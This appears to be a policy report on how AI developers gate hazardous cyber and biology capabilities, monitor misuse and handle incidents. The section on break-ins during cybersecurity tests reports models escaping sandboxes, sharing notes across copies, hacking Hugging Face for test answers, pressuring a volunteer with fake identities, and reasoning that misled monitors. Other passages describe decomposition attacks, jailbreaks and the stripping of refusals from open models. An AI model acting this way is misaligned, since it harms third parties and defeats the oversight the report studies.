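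None of these three bills will become law in 2026, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Most of that act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if it became law in March 2027, government evaluators might not start routine testing until September 2028. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months. Until the evaluators were in place, the government would have to rely mainly on the emergency power to halt a model, which the act would give the Secretary of Commerce almost immediately.

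## How do developers restrict who can use a hazardous capability?

For most of 2026, AI companies decided for themselves who could use their most capable models, except during the weeks in June and July when the US government intervened. The decision is hardest when attackers and defenders want the same help. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang may both ask a model to find weaknesses in the hospital's network, and a developer that refuses everyone also denies help to the hospital.

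### From no release to general release

A developer can hold a model back entirely. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because it had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A slightly less strict option is to give the model only to a few chosen partners. Trusted access is wider because people can apply for it, though the developer checks who they are and what they plan to do.

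A developer can also sell the results of a model's work without letting customers instruct the model. In August, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who had obtained someone else's code.

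The least strict option considered here is general release with safeguards, in which anyone can use the model but filters block its hazardous abilities. Astra had reached this stage by late November. Ordinary customers could use it with standard safeguards, but access with fewer refusals was available only through organisations that OpenAI had approved for its highest cybersecurity tier. All these options require the developer to control the computers that run the model, so they do not work for a model that anyone can download.

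### Claude Mythos from April to October

Claude Mythos went through most of these stages in six months. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

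Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners: the large technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. They were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, whose public code many companies build on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

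A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had used their head start over attackers to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

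Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them, especially in open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 of these projects, and the model rated 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives a lower figure of 97 patched out of 1,596 reported, or 6%, but its count must include less serious flaws.

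These figures are from early in the process. Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days that software makers usually get before anyone publishes a flaw. But some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The head start therefore helped organisations that already had security engineers the most.

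On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough.

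Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company took only 63 days to go from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version. Anthropic had been improving its filters for months and had some evidence that they worked. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic itself judged that the filters were ready, only days after publicly judging that they were not.

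A general release depends heavily on such filters, because almost anyone can open an account. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes a November report in which the US Government Accountability Office found that safeguards on four major AI platforms could be bypassed.

If Fable 5's filters worked, the public version would not help much with an attack, so its release did not end the defenders' head start. That head start would last until another developer released an equally capable model without good safeguards. Anthropic forecast that this could happen at any time from December 2026.

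Anthropic has since relaxed some of the restrictions. From September, anyone could use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, but not to write code that exploits them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company had restricted Mythos Preview in April because it could both find and exploit flaws. In October, Anthropic began letting security professionals apply to use its strongest models through a programme with three levels of access.

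### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI opened a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity on 5 February, two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user could be the code's owner or someone who plans to attack the system that runs it, and the developer can't tell which from the wording.

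In August, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The tiers are based on the two kinds of safeguard on its models, filters outside the model and refusals trained into it. Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model. Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the Blue version 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference for this kind of work, because the model still refused. Blue is meant for more routine defensive jobs, such as investigating a break-in or analysing malicious software. The test was OpenAI's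 own and mainly measured willingness. On one of OpenAI's tests of skill at finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary model.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out similar tiers, and OpenAI publishes a guide to its own.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Identity check; decision usually in two days |
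| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Evidence of past work; up to 75 users; two weeks or more |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Joint review with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work similar to Defense Access | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on the newest |
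| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and research | Separate approval for the strongest cyber model |

In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model whose first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI reserved the model for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and have strong security. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a lower tier of access that lets vetted organisations use the company's main models for biological work.

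OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a third arrangement, for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Their researchers get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which have both helpful and harmful applications, but the models still block anything associated with weapons. Anthropic's programme for life scientists likewise relaxes the biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1 and leaves its other safeguards in place.

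Developers have a harder time judging applicants in biology than in cybersecurity. A security tester can show that the work is legitimate with written permission from the owner of the system under test, but a virus has no owner who can give permission to study it. OpenAI therefore assesses the applicant's institution, including its biosafety controls, its security and its intended use of the model.

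### Checking each request against the user's standing

Under most of these programmes, a developer vets a user once and relaxes the safeguards for that user across a whole field. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes a more precise system that sorts hazardous knowledge into categories and sets a different check for each.

Experts first divide a field into small pieces. Work with a dangerous pathogen, for example, includes obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and using special equipment. They estimate how often people use each piece for harmless and harmful purposes, then give it a risk level. In Wybitul's example for biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, instructions for a common gene-editing method require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

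The system then classifies what the model is writing, checks whether the user holds the credential for that category, and either lets the answer through or blocks it and tells the user which credential is missing. When the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model finish, record the exchange, and review the answer before the user sees it.

Wybitul's main example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need to know this, but the answer could also be one part of a harmful project. Three people might ask it:

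- An anonymous user gets no answer, only a message that the topic requires a biosafety certificate.
- A student who has proved their identity gets the same message. The student can read the gene-editing instructions, but proof of identity does not open the higher category.
- A researcher whose certificate is on file gets the full answer, and the system can keep a record of it.

The question is worded the same way in all three cases, so a filter that reads only the text would have to allow it for everyone or block it for everyone. Users' descriptions of themselves wouldn't reliably help the filter tell them apart, because anyone can claim to be a vaccine researcher. Credential checks also make it harder to split a plainly harmful question into several innocent-looking ones (a decomposition attack), because those questions now require a credential too.

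The student's refusal is the hardest to justify, because immunology courses teach this material and a student who does not handle dangerous pathogens has no reason to hold a certificate for doing so. A developer could move the topic to a lower category or accept a letter from the university, but either exception would also make it easier for an impostor to get access. Wybitul suggests temporary manual approval for researchers in countries that do not issue suitable certificates, and a similar arrangement could work for students.

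Wybitul argues that access controls cannot make things worse for users whose requests a model would otherwise refuse, since those users can either accept the refusal or get verified. This is true if the developer doesn't change which topics the model refuses. But a developer with a verification scheme may be tempted to refuse more, because it can tell legitimate users who complain to apply for verification.

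Requiring verification for requests that models now answer freely would impose a new burden on everyone who makes them. To estimate the largest burden this could create in biology, Wybitul imagines a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. It would affect about 0.85% of all queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that one existing set of filters refuses by mistake. Most users would never notice the system, but a virologist might encounter it in nearly every conversation until verified.

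Nobody has tested the full scheme, and the classifier is its hardest part. Developers could train a separate model for each level of access, but might then have to maintain dozens. Wybitul also proposes storing each sensitive field in its own module inside the model, so that an attacker who disabled the module to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge. This idea remains theoretical. Separate filters of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI already run are the practical choice, but they are often less capable than the model they monitor, and a user can exploit that difference.

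### Know-your-customer checks

To restrict access, developers need to know who the user is. They have borrowed a method from banks, which must run "know-your-customer" checks to make it harder for criminals to move money. A bank confirms a customer's identity, finds out who really owns a company that opens an account, and watches for transactions that do not fit the customer's stated business.

AI companies now vet users who want fewer safeguards. An individual applying to Anthropic's programme needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company must give its legal name, address and registration number. An established security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access must also supply proof such as a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work.

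In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), Microsoft proposes that governments expand these checks and apply them at several points in the AI industry. Firms that rent out computing power would check customers who want enough of it to build a frontier model, and developers would check those who want elevated access to hazardous capabilities. Both would have to find out who ultimately controls the access and whether later activity suggests a stolen account, evasion or serious misuse.

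Checking at more than one point makes sense because someone a developer has turned away could otherwise rent computers and train or run a different model. Identifying the ultimate owner matters because a criminal group or a hostile government can apply through a respectable-looking company. Microsoft also wants countries to agree on minimum standards for verification, record-keeping and when to look more closely, so that applicants cannot go wherever the rules are weakest. Microsoft rents out computing power, so it would bear some of the cost of these checks, but a large company can absorb that cost more easily than a small competitor.

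Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2 per user. Such checks deter people who fear being traced and help investigators after an incident, but they can't establish what a user intends. Someone planning harm would pass if they had a clean record and a genuine certificate.

### Costs and replies

The most common complaint is that safeguards stop legitimate work. Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. At launch, Fable 5's filters also caught many biology and chemistry requests that had nothing to do with weapons.

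Developers say they made their first filters deliberately broad and are now narrowing them. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic's biology filters intervened 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary questions than they had at Fable 5's launch, and its cybersecurity filters interrupted programmers about 60% less per session. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI states that it aims for very few users to need trusted access. These improvements mostly help people who ask simple questions. Professional biologists still need approval to use Anthropic's strongest model for research.

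Restricted access can also favour large firms. Most launch partners for Mythos Preview were among the world's biggest technology companies, and several sell security products that compete with those of firms that did not get the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Independent researchers still cannot apply for the highest access tiers at Anthropic or OpenAI. Access also depends on location. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

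The best argument for giving large firms access first is that their software runs almost everywhere. Mozilla's 271 repairs protected everyone who installed the new version of Firefox, and Anthropic estimated that an attack on a typical partner in the June group could affect more than 100 million people. Willison, an independent developer outside the programme, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic has also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, though credits help maintainers who lack tools more than those who lack time.

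This defence justifies a short head start better than a permanent advantage. Once the most important software is patched, a small security firm has as strong a case for access to the model as a large one. Anthropic's lowest tier partly addresses this, since it is open to individuals and aims for a decision in two days.

For most of the year, applicants could not find out what they had to show. In June, Anthropic had published no criteria for access to Mythos and had no date for a formal programme. Its October rules largely fix this problem in cybersecurity, because they list the evidence required from each kind of applicant and allow people to reapply after seven days. Applicants who meet the criteria may still be refused, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. OpenAI publishes only the general factors it considers, such as the intended use and the applicant's ability to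 strengthen cybersecurity more widely. According to its troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed.

Companies have some reason to be vague about their criteria, since impostors could use a full list to work out what to forge. But this is a better reason to keep the methods of checking secret than to keep the requirements secret. Anthropic's published list mostly contains things that are hard to fake, such as a place in a public register or an accreditation that staff can confirm with the issuer.

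Verification also takes away some of users' privacy, because it ties a real name to each question. A security researcher's questions may reveal which companies have unfixed flaws, which would make the records valuable to a thief. Since June, Anthropic has by default kept all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It logs every time staff look at the data and promises not to train models on it. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the data on computers the customer controls and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Large companies will benefit most, while individual researchers will still have to trust Anthropic with their data.

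Finally, vetting a person does not prevent someone else from using the account. OpenAI now requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, so a thief who has only the password cannot get in. It also forbids members from sharing or reselling access. Anthropic limits how many users each organisation can have in its higher tiers, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access until it reduces the number. These measures work well against outside thieves, but a dishonest employee with a valid key can get past them.

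The risk of misuse grows with the number of approved users. Suppose, for illustration, that each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of an account or misusing it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one case in a year is 63% with 1,000 users and over 99.99% with 10,000, where the expected number of cases is ten. Anthropic has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced defensive tools. A programme of that size is almost certain to admit some attackers, so the developer has to keep monitoring how people use their access.

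## What does monitoring after release reveal that testing missed?

Monitoring shows who wants a dangerous capability and how they try to get it, which no test of a model can show. In 2026 companies also found, sometimes months later, that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. Monitoring is much worse at showing what resulted from a model's help, because the developer can see the conversation but not the laboratory or the victim's network.

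### What a developer can observe

When a model runs on its developer's computers, every request and answer passes through them. Automated filters can block an exchange as it happens or flag it for later review, and staff can search whatever the company has stored and compare accounts, for example by internet address. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, some leads come from partners and public sources. Investigators then read the activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts and use what they have learned to improve the safeguards.

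Comparing accounts and sessions matters because careful users spread their work across them. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an Iranian user who developed malware through free accounts in 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the job into smaller pieces over later sessions. A test of single requests would have recorded the high refusal rate and missed this weakness.

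Other activity stays hidden from the developer. Some business customers have "zero data retention", so the developer does not keep their conversations. Someone using a stolen access key looks like its owner. After users copy an answer into their own files, the developer learns nothing more unless they come back. A group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket, then returned within hours to ask why the test had failed. If the test had succeeded, they might have had no reason to mention it to Claude.

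### The threat reports of 2026

The September report covers seven kinds of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biology. Its cases show how attackers combine skills that evaluators usually test separately. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations and had Claude search security products for unknown flaws, even when the group was away. Other criminals stole access keys from Anthropic's customers and used them to run attacks, in one case for about three weeks. Testing the model could not have revealed this weakness, which was in how customers protected their keys.

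Anthropic describes five cases in biology. One began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer whatever Claude refused. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments with bird flu. The filters kept this researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help they gave was mainly clerical. A third user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same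 knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. The cases are good evidence that scientists in these institutions want the models and will evade restrictions to get them, but weak evidence that anyone is using the models to build a weapon.

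Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. Google published a tracker of attempts at distillation, which means training other models on its models' answers to copy their abilities. Anthropic found distillation by seven Chinese laboratories and counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July.

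Case studies like these cannot give a rate of misuse, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. Its broader count for cybersecurity covers 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary. But this count cannot show how many people misused the models without being caught. The September report found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one copying campaign. This may mean their safeguards work, but those models were also newer, and Anthropic had given Mythos to few users.

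Investigators also can't measure uplift properly, because they have no comparison group of attackers working without the model. And they can't always stop the harm. The operator of the biology platform returned within days of being banned. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, and banning the account did not affect the finished system, which runs on local computers with a different model.

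### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in July and August that their models had hacked real systems during tests of their cyber skills.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the best-known case back to 12 May, when a model in training left a note for other copies in a shared software store. On 26 May, a copy found a way onto the internet. One OpenAI team saw signs of both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled the store's outage in July did not realise what those signs meant. Staff rebuilt the store and restarted the tests. Within days, copies of the model reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test.

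Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself and announced it on 16 July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later.

The evidence for all of this was in the records of what the models had done, and their test scores would not have revealed it. Most of the copies already had the answer they needed, but some had read a public version of the grading rules and thought they also had to find it in the intended way. OpenAI's grading did not check for that, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

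OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents within two days. The testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a mistake in environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it before the repository's security software removed it.

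In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A later Anthropic assessment describes a much wider search of 481 million transcripts. Automated screening picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further incidents as serious as these four.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes a similar problem that occurred in late July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in a cyber test so that models could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused.

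| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | The institute's security monitoring |
| How long it took | 54 days from the first internet access to the alarm | About three months for the earliest of the first three; about seven for the fourth | Up to three days, then one hour to contain it |
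| Who was told | Hugging Face, the public, law enforcement and other authorities | Affected organisations, Irregular and the public | The National Cyber Security Centre, GitHub, the developers, other affected parties and the public |
| Did American state law require a report? | Probably not | Probably not | No, because the laws apply to developers |

These discoveries depended heavily on organisations telling one another what they knew. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI recognise what its models had done, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website from a misconfigured test, according to a statement by OpenAI (2026). The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, so without these disclosures the incident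 from January might still be unknown.

The British institute reported the discovery to the national cybersecurity authority the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days after the alarm. That is a long time if the same model is running in other tests.

Only the deception clause of the state laws could have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think the clause's hardest condition to meet would be a materially higher catastrophic risk. KQED thinks the clause's exception for tests excludes OpenAI's test altogether, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the test was designed to elicit hacking skill, not an attack on another company. Their reading fits the wording better, but it still leaves unclear whether the incident had to be reported. They also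 note that a developer may need to investigate an incident before it knows whether the law requires a report, even though the purpose of reporting is to produce the information that such an investigation would uncover.

California also requires companies to summarize the risks of using their models internally, but those summaries would not reliably have helped. They are normally due every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and a company could leave out a break-in that it did not regard as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

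### How to design a reporting system

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and other products have long collected reports of adverse events, meaning harm or near-harm discovered during a product's use. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose collecting such reports for AI because many risks depend on how people use a model and may not appear in tests. Their design starts with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they warn against vague duties.

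The summer's incidents suggest that reports should come from several kinds of people. Reports from developers alone would have revealed the Hugging Face incident late, and reports from victims alone would have missed most of Anthropic's incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that other safety-critical industries draw on many sources. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. A reporting system for AI could take reports from developers, outside testers, business customers and people whose computers a model has attacked.

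Wei and Heim separate near misses from hazards, which are flaws in a system that have not yet led to any event. A test environment with an open internet connection is a hazard. The malicious code that the volunteer refused is a near miss, and it came close enough to success to be worth studying. Near misses provide much of the same information as disasters, with far less harm. But a company may have a long list of near misses only because it looked hard for them.

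Wei and Heim explain that a reporting system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. The one for learning might keep the names of people who report confidential, rather than take anonymous reports, so that officials can still contact them with questions. Mandatory reports of severe events would go to a regulator that can impose penalties.

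First reports are often wrong, so follow-up matters as much as speed. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found by the end of July that its models affected more organisations than it first reported. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic also revised its account. In July, it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure, in which Claude had reasonably believed that the real systems were simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. A regulator that stopped investigating after the July report would have recorded a badly configured test and missed a problem with the models.

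Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend a short notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency. They also want officials to have the power to investigate. The state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, which would not have shown how hard it was for the models to escape or whether staff had seen earlier warnings.

### When a model needs testing again

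A test result can go out of date when the tools, safeguards or computing time change, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI's tests, for example, assumed that each copy of the model worked alone. If 100 isolated copies each have a 1% chance of finding a way out, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, but usually only one or two will. If the copies can leave notes for each other, one that finds a way out can share it with the rest, and all 100 can get out.

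Customers can also change a model. Gailmard and colleagues note that companies adapting a general-purpose model for their own product may unintentionally weaken its safety features.

New versions can behave more or less safely than the old ones. In September, AISI found that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through shared software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Anthropic recreated the conditions of its Mythos 5 incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Nobody could have predicted either change from the earlier models' results.

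A developer could reasonably commit to a fresh evaluation after any of these events:

- further training that changes the model's parameters
- a new tool, internet access or a way for copies to communicate
- weaker filters or a much larger group of users
- a large increase in the computing time that users can afford to spend on a task
- an incident or pattern of use that earlier tests did not cover, including one at another company

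A small update does not justify weeks of work, so the developer could first run a short set of tests that are sensitive to change, then repeat the full evaluation if the results differ noticeably from earlier ones. It should also set a date for review in case nothing on the list happens. The British institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and no single event would have shown its staff that this judgement was out of date. It admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved.

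### Does monitoring come too late?

Monitoring after release may seem useless against the worst dangers. A company can learn from minor frauds how to prevent later ones, but even one engineered pandemic would be a catastrophe.

However, a large attack takes preparation, and some of it may be visible. Anthropic found the bird flu project in its very early phases. Filters can also block a request before anyone investigates it. Even an event that does little damage can expose a capability early enough for people to act. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and responded by locking away the model responsible and delaying its largest training runs. Fortune (2026) reports that a few weeks later OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra until it had better security.

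This answer holds only if the preparation involves a monitored model and somebody notices in time. Anthropic's first incident took seven months to find, which could be long enough for a biological attack. Live monitoring is much more useful, and both Anthropic and the British institute are adding it to their tests. Anthropic tried its new monitors on the records of the earlier incidents. The monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. Others, which check a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning insisted that it was in a simulation, which led these monitors to classify it as one too.

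The objection therefore holds against relying on monitoring alone. If a capability could cause a catastrophe on its first use, the developer needs restrictions in place before release. Monitoring can then help the developer find out whether people are getting around those restrictions.

### Does monitoring invade users' privacy?

People discuss their health, work and private lives with AI models, and monitoring means that a stranger may read what they wrote. It can even affect people who have never used the company's products. Anthropic reports that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic's investigators saw confidential business documents and working passwords from people who thought they were using a different model. Governments may also demand stored conversations.

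False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose 100 out of 100 million conversations are dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Staff who read every flagged conversation would intrude on more than 1,100 harmless ones for each dangerous one they found.

Developers can reduce this intrusion by using several automated stages before a person reads anything, as Anthropic did in its search of test transcripts. They can also set time limits, log access, and leave names out of published reports. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions in its biology cases because identifying them could expose them to harm.

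A filter that runs during the conversation does not need to store anything, which suits customers who want no data retained. But it cannot connect requests from different days or accounts, and many of the users in the September report avoided detection by dividing up their work. The biology platform also used a zero-retention service to hide its traffic. Some retention is therefore hard to avoid for models that could materially help someone make a weapon. The case for retention is much weaker for less capable models, including those that gave the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help.

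## What can be done about models that anyone can copy or that are never released?

Identity checks, filters and usage records all depend on outsiders reaching a model through its developer's computers. They do nothing about an open-weight model that people run on their own machines, and they often don't apply to a model that only the developer's staff use. These two cases need different remedies. A company can't control a model's weights once it has published them. It still controls a model that it uses only internally, but few outsiders know what that model can do.

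### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer that finds a problem in a model it hosts on its own computers can tighten the filters, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that an open-weight release permanently removes all these options, because anyone can copy the files, pass them on and run them in private.

Model weights are also easy to move. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Less hardware is needed over time to run a model of a given capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* an August 2025 finding that models small enough for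 a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

Safeguards are also easily lost once a model is released. A person running the model can leave out the filters, and can remove the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. CFG's *Beyond the binary* describes the cost and effort of such changes as minimal. It also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting the model for their own purposes.

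With recent open models, attackers may not need to retrain them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hazardous cyber or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

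Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, the American government's testing office, reached a similar view of the earlier model, GLM-5.2. CAISI found that the model would help to develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. It also thought the model might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. Stronger refusals would be worth having because they stop people who are merely curious or impulsive, though not anyone prepared to retrain the model.

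### Testing for a user who alters the model

Testers of an open-weight model therefore need to examine the most dangerous version that a capable user could make from it, rather than the published version. That means training out the refusals, training the model further in the relevant field, giving it good tools and allowing many attempts. The experiment in which twenty worked solutions and further training extended what small models could solve is a good reason to include the extra training.

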